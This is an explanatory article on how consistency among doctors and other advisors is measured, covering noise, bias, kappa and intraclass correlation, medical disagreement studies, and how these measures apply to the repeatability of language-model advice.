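# Consistency standards for professional advisors and what they imply for AI advice

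## What does it mean for an advisor to be consistent, and how is it measured?

An advisor is consistent to the extent that the same facts lead to the same advice. Doctors, lawyers, tax preparers and financial advisers answer questions that require judgment, such as whether a lump needs a biopsy or how much of a pension to hold in shares, and judgments of the same facts vary. Medicine, psychology and the science of measurement each have their own terms and statistics for consistency. Researchers now also apply these to AI advisors, mostly large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

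Researchers measure an advisor's consistency in two ways. *Inter-rater agreement* is how far different advisors agree on the same cases, and *intra-rater agreement* is how far one advisor agrees with his or her own earlier judgments of them. Suppose a surgeon, Dr Ames, reads the history and scan of a 58-year-old man with a painful knee and recommends a knee replacement. Her colleague Dr Boyd reads the same file and recommends six months of physiotherapy. Six months later, a clerk gives Dr Ames the file again with the name removed, and she recommends physiotherapy. Her first recommendation differed from both her colleague's and her own later one. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) makes the same distinction between two or more raters who measure one group of subjects and one rater who measures it in two or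 more trials.

High intra-rater agreement does not guarantee high inter-rater agreement. A surgeon who recommends a replacement to every patient agrees perfectly with herself but often disagrees with her colleagues. Low intra-rater agreement, however, lowers inter-rater agreement, because two people whose own judgments change from month to month will not agree case by case. These changes can be large. Software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average, according to *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*.

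All of this assumes that the facts stay the same. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave The Conversation an example of inconsistency in this sense: a fingerprint analyst who sees only the print declares a match one day and an inconclusive result on another. If the analyst changes her mind after hearing about ballistics evidence, Kahneman classed that as bias instead.

### Consistency is not correctness

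*Noise* is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case, and *bias* is error in a shared direction. Kahneman and his co-authors illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting range. One team is biased because its shots cluster tightly, low and to the left of the bull's-eye, perhaps because the sight on the shared rifle is bent. Another is noisy because its shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. Someone looking at the backs of the targets, where the holes show but the bull's-eye does not, can still see which team's shots scatter but can't tell whether a tight cluster is on the mark.

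An organisation can therefore measure its noise without knowing the right answers. In a *noise audit*, many advisors independently judge the same cases, and the organisers measure how much the judgments vary. Kahneman described the procedure to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, along with an audit of insurance underwriters. Executives had expected variability of about 10%, but the result was closer to 55%.

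Where a right answer does eventually turn up, noise and bias combine by a simple rule. Write each advisor's error as the average error of the whole group, b, plus that advisor's own departure from the average, d. The squared error is then b² + 2bd + d². Averaged over all the judgments, the middle term vanishes, because departures from an average sum to zero. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

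where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial", and also extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as the bias that psychologists had spent decades studying. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel: a patient who goes back to work too early gets no benefit from another who stays at home too long.

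The same equation shows why consistency is no substitute for accuracy. A surgeon whose recovery estimates always run ten days too long has no noise and a mean squared error of 100. A colleague who is right on average, with a standard deviation of eight days, has a mean squared error of 64. The perfectly consistent surgeon is the worse guide. (The rule does depend on squaring. Where a mistake in one direction costs far more than a mistake in the other, as with a missed cancer and a needless biopsy, mean squared error is a poor measure of harm, although the distinction between bias and noise survives.)

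Much advice is a choice between options rather than a number, and in those cases disagreement between advisors implies a minimum error rate. If two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong, as Sibony remarked in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. If two doctors see the same 100 patients and differ on 20, they have made at least 20 errors in 200 diagnoses, an average error rate of at least 10%. The actual rate could be much higher, because both doctors may be wrong about the other 80 patients.

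To measure correctness, a researcher needs a *reference standard*, the answer that counts as right when advisors are scored. The FDA, the US medical regulator, describes it in January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices as the "best available representative truth" about each case. Often this is the opinion of a panel of clinicians. Variation in their opinions makes even a flawless advisor look inconsistent, and the FDA asks the manufacturer to report how much the clinicians varied, among themselves or from one reading to the next.

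### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Advisors can be inconsistent in three ways, and the remedies differ. In *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein imagine two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. One judge may be harsher on average, which is *level noise*. The two may also rank the offenders differently by severity, because one is stern with repeat offenders and the other with people who prey on the vulnerable. This is *pattern noise*. Finally, the same judge may sentence differently when tired or rushed than on a good day, which is *occasion noise*. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three.

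An invented example shows how the calculation works. Three surgeons estimate how many days off work each of three patients will need after a knee operation, and the actual numbers later become known.

| | Dr Ames | Dr Boyd | Dr Cole | Average estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 24 | 18 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Patient 2 | 22 | 34 | 46 | 34 | 30 |
| Patient 3 | 38 | 50 | 44 | 44 | 40 |
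| Surgeon's average | 28 | 34 | 40 | 34 | 30 |

The surgeons average 34 days against a true average of 30, so their bias is 4 days and bias² is 16. Their personal averages are 28, 34 and 40, which differ from the group's average by −6, 0 and 6. Level noise² is the mean of the squares of these differences (36, 0 and 36), which is 24.

Pattern noise is the variation in estimates that can't be predicted from the averages. Dr Ames's estimates are, on average, 6 days below the group's. The group average for Patient 1 is 24 days, so her predicted estimate is 18, but she says 24, which is 6 days higher. For Patient 2 her predicted estimate is 28, but she says 22, which is 6 days lower. Across the table, six of the nine estimates differ from the prediction by 6 days and the other three match it, so pattern noise² is 6 × 36 ÷ 9, which is again 24. As a result, the doctors rank the patients differently.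 Dr Ames expects Patient 2 to recover soonest, while Dr Cole expects Patient 2 to take longest.

In *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer specialists, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) give the general rule as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Here that gives 24 + 24 = 48. Adding bias² gives 64, which is also the average of the nine squared errors. A typical estimate misses by about 8 days, and most of the squared error comes from noise.

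The table also includes occasion noise, which Wahid and colleagues treat as part of pattern noise because a settled opinion can't be distinguished from a passing mood with only one estimate per surgeon per patient. Dr Boyd's estimate of 50 days for Patient 3, for example, is 6 more than his average would predict. If he says 50 again next month, he has a view about patients of that type, but if he says 44, the difference was at least partly a matter of the day. Only repeated judgments of the same case can separate the two, and many studies of professional disagreement never collect them.

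### Percent agreement and kappa

When advice falls into categories, the obvious statistic is *percent agreement*, the share of cases on which two advisors give the same answer. Medical studies often report its complement, *second-opinion discordance*, the share of cases in which a second advisor's conclusion differs materially from the first's. Both figures are easy to understand, but they can make advisors look more consistent than they are because some agreement happens by chance, just as two people flipping coins will agree about half the time.

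*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers examine the same 100 scans. Each calls 10 abnormal, and they agree on 5 of those.

| | Reader B: abnormal | Reader B: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: abnormal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reader A: normal | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 scans, or 90%. Had each reader scattered ten "abnormal" labels at random, they would have coincided on an abnormal scan 10% × 10% = 1% of the time and on a normal one 90% × 90% = 81% of the time, which makes 82% by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the agreement that was available beyond chance:

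kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means advisors agree perfectly, 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

If half the scans instead look abnormal, so that each reader calls 50 of them abnormal, and raw agreement stays at 90%, chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. The readers still disagree on ten scans, but those ten points now take up a fifth of the 50-point gap between chance and perfect agreement, rather than more than half of an 18-point gap. Each disagreement therefore lowers kappa more when a condition is rare.

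*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with real data from veterinary practice. Two eye specialists independently examined 60 dogs and decided whether each was fit for breeding. On the left eyes they agreed in 53 of 60 cases, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18, because nearly every dog passed. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the figures so that passes and failures were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa came to 0.77. Kappa can still be high when the sample is lopsided. The results for the right eyes were almost as lopsided, but the specialists disagreed on only one dog in 58, and kappa was 0.91.

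Some statisticians regard the low kappa values as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* summarises their two complaints. Two raters may both pass most cases because they correctly recognise that most deserve to pass, but the kappa formula counts the resulting agreement as luck. It does so because it rests on an unrealistic model in which raters always guess. The complaints are fair, but the dogs' left eyes suggest that a low kappa can also be a useful warning. Kowalska and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each verdict and found 94% for "fit to breed" but 22% for "unfit". The purpose of the examination was to exclude unfit dogs, and the specialists hardly agreed on which dogs those were. In the example of the scans, the same calculation gives 94% for normal and 50% for abnormal. Any one of these measures can mislead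 on its own, so a study that reports raw agreement, kappa and both category figures better shows readers where raters agree and where they don't.

Authors often translate kappa into words. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and Altman's 1991 version labels the same range "good". The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* compares the two scales and comments that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. The cut-offs are conventions, and Kowalska and colleagues call them "somewhat arbitrary". No experiment established that 0.61 is enough for a cancer diagnosis or a tax return.

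### The intraclass correlation

For numerical judgments such as days, doses or prices, researchers usually report the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the cases rather than the raters. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) express it as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance.

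The knee patients supply an example. Their average estimates were 24, 34 and 44 days, which have a variance of about 67. Level noise² and pattern noise² were 24 each. The intraclass correlation is therefore 67 ÷ (67 + 24 + 24), or about 0.58. (Statistical software corrects for small samples and would return a slightly lower figure; nine estimates are in any case far too few, and Koo and Li advise at least 30 varied cases and three raters.)

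The formula also has a weakness, because its result depends partly on how much the patients differ. If the true recovery times had been 20, 40 and 60 days and the surgeons had strayed from them exactly as before, the variance between patients would be about 267 and the intraclass correlation about 0.85, although the surgeons would be no more consistent. Koo and Li warn that a low value may reflect cases that resemble one another, and they say that no standard value for acceptable reliability exists. They still offer labels, and call anything under 0.5 "poor". A figure of 0.44 would therefore be "poor" as an intraclass correlation and "moderate" as a kappa on either of the usual scales.

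Readers should also check which version of the intraclass correlation coefficient a study used. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, distinguish an "agreement" form, which counts differences between raters' averages as error, from a "consistency" form, which ignores them. In the surgeons' case the consistency form gives 67 ÷ (67 + 24), or about 0.74. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they diverge, because the gap is a sign that some raters rate systematically high or low. The agreement form is the relevant one for a person seeking advice. If a surgeon adds six days to every estimate, it doesn't help her patients that she ranks them in the same order as her colleagues do. Studies may also report the reliability of several raters' average, which would be about 0.81 for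 the three surgeons, but that figure does not apply to somebody who sees only one of them.

### From human advisors to AI advisors

NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), the US standards institute's guide to measurement uncertainty, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. *Repeatability* is the closeness of successive results under the same conditions, including the same procedure, observer, instrument and location, within a short time. *Reproducibility* is closeness under changed conditions, and anyone who reports it has to specify which conditions changed. A surgeon can hardly meet the repeatability conditions, because she will remember the case if asked again within the hour and will no longer be quite the same observer after six months. The conditions are easier to meet with an AI model, because a tester can enter the same text in a new conversation and be sure that nothing carries over,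 provided that any memory feature is off.

Such a test can find inconsistency in a language model because of how the model generates text. As people ordinarily use it, the model builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. A different early draw can lead to a different recommendation. Sibony and Sunstein described algorithms as noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs, but that description fits a fixed scoring formula better than a language model used this way.

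Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied both terms to medical questions in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*. They tested repeatability by giving a model each case 100 times with identical wording and settings, and reproducibility by comparing five prompts that each called for a different style of diagnostic reasoning. Neither property correlated with diagnostic accuracy, just as low noise does not imply low bias.

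The older vocabulary fits AI advisors reasonably well, as long as one remembers that the causes differ. *The Dice Roll Method (2026)*, a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, divides the variation in their answers among random sampling, the phrasing of the prompt, differences between models, and drift over time or between versions. Set beside the human terms, the division looks like this:

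| Human advisors | Nearest AI counterpart | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise: one advisor, same case, another day | Separate sessions with one model | Nothing, or only details that should not matter, such as phrasing |
| Level noise: one advisor is more cautious on average | One model is more cautious on average than another | The model |
| Pattern noise: advisors weigh particular cases differently | Models weigh particular cases differently | The model, across many cases |
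| An advisor changes his or her practice over the years | The provider updates the model | The version or the date |

Separate sessions with one model resemble one surgeon on different days, and different models resemble different surgeons. *MÖVE (2026)*, a German benchmark of language models for public administration, makes the same distinction when it uses models as graders, treating the stability of one grader over ten repeated runs separately from agreement between graders. But its stability figures are ranges for an average score, and an average over 200 items can hold steady while individual items flip in both directions. The figures therefore don't show how stable the advice on one person's question would be. Model updates also need to be treated separately. *The Dice Roll Method* warns that drift looks like noise in a snapshot, so a tester who pools answers from March and June may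 mistake a changed model for an erratic one.

*Cross-session consistency* is the extent to which an AI advisor gives the same substantive advice on the same facts in separate conversations. Two replies give the same substantive advice if a person following either one would do the same thing. "See your doctor this week" and "book an appointment in the next few days" match, even if the replies differ in length, tone or order of points. "Go to an emergency department tonight" does not match them, even if the explanation is identical. The amount, the deadline and any condition attached to the action are part of the advice, but an added warning is part of it only if it would change what the person does.

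Automatic measures of similarity can miss differences in the recommended action. Shyr and colleagues scored how close whole responses were in meaning by converting each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. This method ignores trivial rewording, but it only gives a degree of similarity, and "stop the tablets" and "keep taking the tablets" share most of their content. The same researchers also measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, which may help a developer find an unstable answer, but the person who receives the answer can't see this measure. For advice, it is safer to sort replies by recommended action, using categories fixed before anyone reads the replies. Coarser categories produce higher agreement. The veterinary specialists' percentages, for example, came from collapsing four grades of severity into a yes or a no.

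Once the replies are sorted, two measures describe their consistency. Suppose that in seven of ten sessions on the same symptoms the advice is to wait, and in the other three it is to see a doctor today. The *majority share*, the proportion of sessions that give the most common answer, is 70%. *Pairwise disagreement* is the chance that two randomly chosen sessions give different advice. Ten sessions form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them conflict, so pairwise disagreement is 47%. Someone who asks again in a new session therefore has close to an even chance of getting the opposite advice.

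## How often do doctors disagree, with each other and with themselves?

Medicine has its own form of noise audit, the reading study, in which many doctors independently judge the same slides, scans or patients. One of the most thorough is B-Path, a US study of breast biopsies by Joann Elmore of the University of Washington and her colleagues. A pathologist examines a breast biopsy under the microscope and assigns it to a category, from benign to invasive cancer. The two categories in between are *atypia*, in which cells look abnormal but do not amount to cancer, and *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), in which cancerous-looking cells are still confined to the milk ducts. A diagnosis of atypia can lead to years of closer surveillance, and a diagnosis of DCIS can lead to surgery and radiation.

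### Breast biopsies

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per biopsy. Three internationally recognised specialists read every slide separately, then met to settle their differences, and their consensus served as the reference standard. The pathologists' diagnoses matched the consensus in 75.3% of 6,900 readings.

At least nine months later, 49 of them read the same 60 slides again, which gave an intra-rater figure for each category:

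| Diagnosis | Pathologist matches the panel | Two pathologists match each other | Pathologist matches own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Agreement is high at the two ends of the scale and fairly high for DCIS, but much lower for atypia. This is partly because a pathologist can misread invasive cancer only as something milder, but can misread atypia as something milder or more severe. When the panel diagnosed atypia, 35% of readings were milder and 17% were more severe. Elmore and colleagues also thought the categories themselves contributed to the disagreement. In a passage quoted in The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, they described "subjective boundaries imposed on a biological continuum".

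Surprisingly, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia 53% of the time (last column), not much more than the 43% for two different pathologists. Each would nearly always have repeated his or her own diagnosis if they disagreed because each had a settled personal definition of atypia. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if one pathologist read every slide. This is occasion noise, perhaps mixed with some real change of practice over nine months. Pattern noise seems to add little for atypia, although Sibony and Sunstein suspected that it is often the largest kind.

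The panel itself may have been wrong. Its three members had agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before they conferred, and their separate readings of atypia cases matched their eventual consensus 80% of the time. Nobody had shown that their diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did. In 17 cases where the panel had been split and its final answer differed from the participants' most common one, Elmore's team tried substituting the participants' answer, and the results hardly changed. That makes the 75.3% figure more robust as a measure of disagreement, though both standards are still doctors' opinions.

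The figure also depends heavily on the choice of slides. The organisers deliberately included many cases from the hard categories, so atypia and DCIS made up 60% of the test, whereas most American women who have a breast biopsy have benign tissue. Elmore and colleagues later recalculated the results for the mix of diagnoses found among women in their fifties. The ASCO Post reported that, on that mix, the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses and find 4.6% too severe and 3.2% too mild. Reweighting the same readings thus lowered disagreement from about 25% to about 8%.

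A diagnosis of atypia, however, is less reliable in the ordinary mix of cases. The panel would confirm only about 38% of those diagnoses and would downgrade more than half. Benign biopsies are so much more common than atypia that even a low rate of mistakes among them can produce more false diagnoses of atypia than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 biopsies 900 are benign and 50 show atypia. A pathologist who recognises half of the atypia (25 cases) and mistakes 4% of the benign biopsies for it (36 cases) reports atypia 61 times and is right 25 times, or 41%.

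The pathologists could partly tell which of their readings were likely to differ from the panel's. They matched the panel in 82% of the readings for which they wanted no second opinion and in 63% of those for which they did. Those who read 20 or more breast cases a week matched the panel only somewhat more often than those who read fewer than five (80% versus 72%).

Pathologists are far more consistent with themselves on a narrow question they have just been trained to answer. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, a 2026 report on a course for 751 pathologists, participants judged what share of a tumour's cells carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide whether to offer immunotherapy. They scored 15 samples on one day and again on the next. Their two answers matched in 95.9% of 4,441 comparisons on whether the share reached 1% (a kappa of 0.87), and in 91.4%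 on whether it reached 50% (0.83), which means about one answer in twelve at the 50% cut-off changed overnight. These figures probably overstate the pathologists' consistency, because they had only one night to forget the samples.

A patient's later history doesn't always settle whether a diagnosis was right. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish specialists reread ten biopsies on which local pathologists had failed to reach consensus. All ten women had since had a further excision that proved benign and then a normal mammogram. Those results don't show whether the cells in the first sample should have been called atypia.

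### Scans and mammograms

Breast screening in England provides disagreement data on a much larger scale, because two readers examine each woman's mammogram and independently decide whether to recall her for further tests. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed these decisions for 401,682 women at 22 centres. The readers were doing their normal work, on cases that no researcher had picked for difficulty. The two readers disagreed more often about women who had cancer than about women who did not.

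High overall agreement may therefore come mostly from the healthy majority, as with the dogs in the veterinary study. Quinn and colleagues compared several statistics, including *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa*. With two possible answers, it equals twice the raw agreement, minus one. In the earlier example of 100 scans with 90% agreement, it is 0.80, while Cohen's kappa was 0.44. The same readers can therefore appear more or less consistent depending on which statistic a study reports.

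Cancer diagnoses are a firmer reference standard here than a panel, but they are incomplete. Women whom neither reader recalls usually do not have a biopsy, so a cancer that both readers missed is found only if it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. The number of shared mistakes among the cases both readers called normal is therefore unknown.

Smaller studies have measured doctors' agreement both with themselves and with each other. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 detailed CT scans of the lungs twice, looking for abnormal tissue. They changed their minds on 11, 14, 15 and 21 scans between the first and second readings. The kappa for self-agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, and the kappa for agreement between radiologists ranged from 0.36 to 0.73. The radiologist with the lowest self-agreement also agreed least with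 the other three, as one would expect.

In *Imaging Efficacy of [18F]CTT1057 PET/CT in Patients with Biochemically Recurrent Prostate Cancer*, a 2025 trial of a tracer for finding prostate cancer that has returned after treatment, three readers judged the same 171 scans. All three agreed on 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.66. They differed partly in how readily they saw disease, which is level noise as described in the previous section. One called 56 scans positive, another 62 and the third 69. Each reader also looked at 19 scans a second time. Two repeated every answer, and the other changed two, for a kappa of 0.61. The confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 1.00, so that reader's true consistency could be anywhere from slight to perfect. Many intra-rater figures in medicine come from rereading exercises of about this size, added to a study with some other purpose.

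None of these kappas shows who was right. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Readers in Contrast-Enhanced Harmonic Imaging Endoscopic Ultrasound Interpretation*, a May 2026 study of pancreatic tumours, did have tissue to check against. Doctors at three levels of experience interpreted ultrasound recordings from 118 patients, all of whom had had a needle biopsy, which confirmed the common form of pancreatic cancer in 85. Agreement was poor throughout. Kappa for how strongly the tumour took up an injected contrast agent was 0.27 among trainees, 0.42 among readers of intermediate experience and 0.27 among experts. For how the contrast washed out again, kappa among the experts was −0.22, which is worse than chance. The study attributes this to experts using the categories in systematically different ways, rather than to random slips. Although a biopsy can show whether a tumour was cancer, it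 can't settle which expert's idea of "washout" was correct.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists reach most diagnoses by interviewing the patient and comparing the answers with the criteria in a manual, usually the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. Before the fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013, the association tested its draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

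The main results are in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). A selection of the adult diagnoses shows the spread:

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites together | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
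| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.18 and 0.76 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04 and 0.19 |

What a kappa of 0.28 means for a patient is not obvious. The field trials used a version called the intraclass kappa, which treats the two clinicians as interchangeable, and this allows a simple translation. If a share p of patients receive a diagnosis, and one clinician has just given it to someone, then the chance that the second clinician gives it too is

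p + kappa × (1 − p)

At the Houston site, 36% of patients had major depression, and the kappa for that diagnosis was 0.25. If one clinician diagnosed a patient with depression, the chance that a second clinician would too was therefore 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 52%. For PTSD at the same site, the prevalence was 42%, the kappa was 0.69, and the chance was 82%.

The pattern resembles the one for biopsies. Clinicians agreed well about dementia but much less well about its milder form, and not at all about a proposed category between depression and anxiety. Agreement on a proposed childhood disorder of persistent irritability was 0.49 at a site with mainly inpatients, but 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites with mainly outpatients. The researchers concluded that clinicians diagnose the disorder more reliably when it is severe.

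Depression is harder to explain this way, because it is neither rare nor new. The authors pointed to *comorbidity*, the presence of several disorders at once. Suppose one clinician finds that a veteran meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and alcohol misuse, and lists all four. Another decides that PTSD accounts for everything and lists only that. The two may have much the same view of the patient but agree only on PTSD, partly because they differ on whether to count the other disorders separately.

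Two features of the design also lower the measured agreement. First, the two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and the patient may have told them different things. Researchers testing the previous edition often had two clinicians watch the same videotaped interview, which removes that source of variation and tends to raise agreement. Second, the DSM-5 trials took patients as they came, with their mixed conditions, while earlier trials had often chosen clearer cases. The results are therefore closer to what a patient would experience in a clinic, but they don't measure noise alone. The trials also provide no intra-rater figure, because no clinician interviewed the same patient twice.

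The field trials had no reference standard, so they cannot show which doctors were right. The researchers gave the example of fever. Doctors might agree perfectly on which patients have a fever while grouping several diseases together.

The trials labelled kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and those from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Before the results came out, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* had objected to lowering the standard for reliability, noting that a study of children's skin lesions had called its own values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". Alcohol use disorder, at 0.40, was therefore "good" on the psychiatrists' scale but would have been "poor" on the dermatologists'. The objection to the labels was reasonable, but different labels would not change the 52% figure.

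Raters can still disagree when they use a more structured interview. In *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders*, published in September 2026, raters used set questions to assess preschool children for attention-deficit and defiance disorders. Across 129 cases, the kappas ranged from 0.44 to 0.52.

### Second opinions

Second opinions involve real decisions about patients, unlike reading studies, which are artificial. They are also the source of the most widely quoted figures about medical disagreement. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the diagnoses 286 patients had when they came to Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, with their final diagnoses. The two were the same in 36 cases (12%). The final diagnosis was "better defined/refined" in 188 (66%) and distinctly different in 62 (21%).

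Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88% of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. The figure is accurate, but it combines new diagnoses with refined ones, and a refinement isn't necessarily a disagreement. A specialist who refines a primary care doctor's "inflammatory arthritis" to "rheumatoid arthritis" has done useful work without contradicting anyone. Second-opinion discordance here means the 21% who received a new diagnosis, plus those whose refined diagnosis changed their treatment. The three categories don't show how many patients were in the second group.

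Even the 21% doesn't measure how often doctors disagree about the same facts. Every patient in the study had a problem that someone thought worth referring to a famous centre. The study included all the patients whom nurse practitioners and physician assistants had referred to the clinic's general internal medicine division over two years, plus an equal number of randomly chosen referrals from physicians. It left out the far larger group whose first diagnosis was so plainly right that nobody referred them. James Naessens, who led the study, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that "it's not going to be 20 percent wrong every time" a patient sees a doctor. The article's headline, *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says*, omits this qualification.

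The second team also had more information. It saw the patient later, when the illness may have become more apparent, and it had the first clinician's findings as well as a major hospital's laboratories and scanners. In Kahneman's fingerprint example, this would be like giving the analyst new evidence. The researchers also treated the final Mayo diagnosis as correct. That is a reasonable working assumption given the extra tests, but no third party checked the diagnosis.

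Doctors disagree less often when they offer a more similar level of care. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, followed all 173 patients who came to a general internal medicine clinic in Utrecht for a second opinion, many of them from doctors who offered a similar level of care. Of these patients, 13% received a new diagnosis. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review, found that the diagnosis changed in 13% to 15% of cases in the studies that reported it.

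The disagreement rate is much higher in some specialties. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a rehabilitation physician and an orthopaedic surgeon together reassessed 485 people with back or neck complaints and agreed with the first surgeon's diagnosis in only 53% of cases. They confirmed a trapped nerve in the neck in 36 of the 99 patients who came with that diagnosis. When they found no spinal cause, they most often attributed the complaints to muscle pain. In cancer care, the rate varies by type of cancer. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* found diagnostic changes important enough to alter treatment in 13 of 120 cases (11%), but in only 1 of 30 bowel cancers compared with 5 of 30 head and neck cancers.

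Second opinions differ most on treatment, which is what a patient acts on. In Utrecht, the second doctor started a new treatment for 56% of patients, including about half of those whose diagnosis stayed the same. In one lung cancer study in the systematic review, the second opinion differed on the diagnosis in 9% of patients, on the stage in 13% and on the recommended therapy in 37%. Studies of diagnosis therefore give too low an estimate of how often doctors' advice differs.

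### When nobody chose the cases

Pathology studies can avoid the selection problem because some hospitals routinely have a second pathologist review cases, whether or not anyone doubts the first report. *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) describes a department where, over six months in the 1990s, a second pathologist checked all 2,694 diagnostic biopsies before the reports went out. A table of such studies in PSQH, a patient-safety magazine, lists the department's rate of major discrepancies as 1.2%.

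Mayo Clinic's pathologists disagreed with outside diagnoses far less often than its internists did. The pathologists re-examine the original slides of patients who come from elsewhere, before treatment begins. Between 2005 and 2010 they reviewed 71,811 cases and found 457 major disagreements, meaning changes of diagnosis that substantially affected the patient's care. The rate was 0.6%, according to the study's abstract, which Allen (2013) reproduced in *From Marie Christine Aubry and colleagues*. The internists' rate of 21% was about 35 times as high, but they met patients with unexplained problems and could order new tests. The pathologists looked again at slides that mostly had one clear answer, and they counted only major changes.

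This study also tested who was right more thoroughly than most. For 86 of the patients with a disputed diagnosis, doctors later took more tissue. It supported the revised diagnosis in 73 cases (85%) and did not match it in the other 13 (15%). So the second opinion was usually better, but trusting it completely would have misled about one in seven of these patients. Most audits use a less independent check. Patel, Bernacki and Zhang (2025), in *Ensuring Diagnostic Integrity*, reported on 1,038 consultations between hospitals in 2023 and 2024. They put the discrepancy rate at 1.6%, although the 13 discrepancies they list come to about 1.3%. Their department reviewed these challenges to its own diagnoses, amended seven and let the others stand.

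In one laboratory, the error rate depended on which cases were reviewed. Pathologists there first reviewed nearly 7,500 randomly chosen cases and found errors in 2.6%, with major errors in 0.4%. They then reviewed 380 consecutive cases from five areas known to be difficult. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors* reports errors in 13.2% of these cases and major errors in 3.2%, about five and eight times the rates in the random review.

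The reported rate of disagreement also depends partly on what counts as a disagreement. *Second opinion pathologic review is a patient safety mechanism* (2013) found that specialists at a large cancer centre changed something in 25% of outside pathology reports, but that only 6.2% of patients had a change that might affect their care.

A 1% disagreement rate in routine review probably understates how often two pathologists would differ if they worked independently. Unlike readers in a study such as B-Path, a reviewer can usually see the colleague's diagnosis, and may accept a borderline call that he or she would not have made unprompted. The reviewer may also count a disagreement only if it seems worth raising. B-Path's 25% overstates the rate for ordinary cases because its slides were difficult.

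### Is there a normal level of disagreement?

Put in order of size, the second-opinion figures look like this:

| Whose diagnosis received a second look | Cases | Material change |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of one pathology laboratory's cases | about 7,500 | 0.4% |
| Slides of patients referred to Mayo Clinic | 71,811 | 0.6% |
| Every diagnostic biopsy in one department | 2,694 | 1.2% |
| Difficult areas at the laboratory in the first row | 380 | 3.2% |
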